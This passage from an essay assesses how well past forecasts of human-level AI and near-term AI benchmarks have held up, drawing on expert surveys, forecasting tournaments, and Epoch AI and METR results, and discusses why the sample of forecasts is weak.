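The disagreement among experts also looks less damning than it did. When forecasts differ by fifty years, most must be wrong, but a few can be right. To identify those few, a reader in 2012 could have looked for the signs Armstrong and Sotala suggested: a good track record, clear and checkable predictions, a problem broken into parts, and a model rather than judgement alone. By then Moravec had a model and a record of accurate hardware forecasts, and Legg had published probabilities and several short-term predictions. The Singularity Institute in 2001 had only one of these advantages, a fairly clear range. *The errors, insights and lessons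 of famous AI predictions*, a later paper on five well-known cases, also concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

A reader who followed this advice would have done reasonably well. But it would also have led them to the Uncertain Future, which broke the problem into parts more carefully than any other project, yet its forecast was no better than a coin flip.

The lack of feedback is the part of the argument that has changed most. In the field Armstrong and Sotala described, hardly anyone had the chance to check their forecasts and correct their mistakes. People now forecast benchmark scores a year ahead and find out how they did. Todd, for example, noticed that he had expected a recent speed-up in AI progress to fade and had misread how scores rise on some tests. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found his later forecasts more accurate.

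### Later experts and superforecasters

Later forecasters had more evidence, but many expected slower progress than the early optimists did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 on when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT was released.

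If the probability rises evenly from 2027 to 2047, the 2023 researchers gave 2028 a 2% chance. Legg had given that year three times as much in 2009, before he could know that human-level AI would not arrive by 2023. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because the researchers' bar was higher than "roughly human level". Wording also affected the answers, as it had in 2016. Participants who named the year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. When the question covered every occupation instead of every task, the researchers' 50% date was 2116, about seventy years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain such a large gap between two similar questions.

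A 2022 tournament offers a cleaner test because its questions had definite answers. Its participants included specialists in AI and other risks, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 questions that had settled by 2025. Four concerned AI: three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and AI specialists gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave the gold medal, which AI won in July 2025, a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Their log scores on that question were −3.8 and −2.5, where closer to zero is better.

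These forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air than was built. Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule. This supports the idea that following a measurable quantity helps, although the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly.

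One question in the tournament, which is still open, was whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%. Legg's 2009 distribution, updated only for the absence of human-level AI by the end of 2022, gives a roughly 60% chance of its arrival by 2030. Bostrom might decline to affirm that human-level AI exists even if it did, but that can't explain most of the difference.

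The pattern continued in spring 2026, when the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the same superforecasters put AGI in 2047, if it comes before 2100.

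Some forecasts were close. Levermore found that the researchers in the 2016 survey had been about right on narrow tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts in the AI Digest survey. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on a test of machine-learning research, slightly too optimistic about coding, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, where some hadn't extended the existing trend. Their largest error was on revenue. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

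Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was likewise unrelated to views about long-term risks. A good record of predicting next year's benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose date for human-level AI to believe. This also weakens the case for trusting Legg or Moravec based on their smaller predictions.

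Even the most bullish forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project published probability distributions for how much AI would speed up its own development. The most aggressive distribution gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

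### Why the sample is weak

The twelve forecasts in the table come from far fewer than twelve independent sources. Legg made two of them, and Yudkowsky or people connected with the Singularity Institute made five, counting the coin and the curve they drew for Bostrom. Several of the forecasters also borrowed from one another. The wider collection has the same problem, since about 70% of it comes from three groups, by Muehlhauser's count.

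All of them were also forecasting the same event, so an arrival in 2028 would test their reliance on hardware only once. It would favour Legg's 2009 forecast over the coin by less than six to one, which is modest support for a forecaster whom graders picked from dozens after seeing how AI developed.

The people grading these forecasts also have their own. Many who now praise the early hardware forecasts follow AI closely because they think it may soon surpass humans. A reader who agrees with Lifland and his colleagues will look at the 2028 column, where Legg is at the top. The median LEAP expert expects AGI much later, and so has more reason to look at the last column, where Legg's 2009 forecast is third from the bottom.
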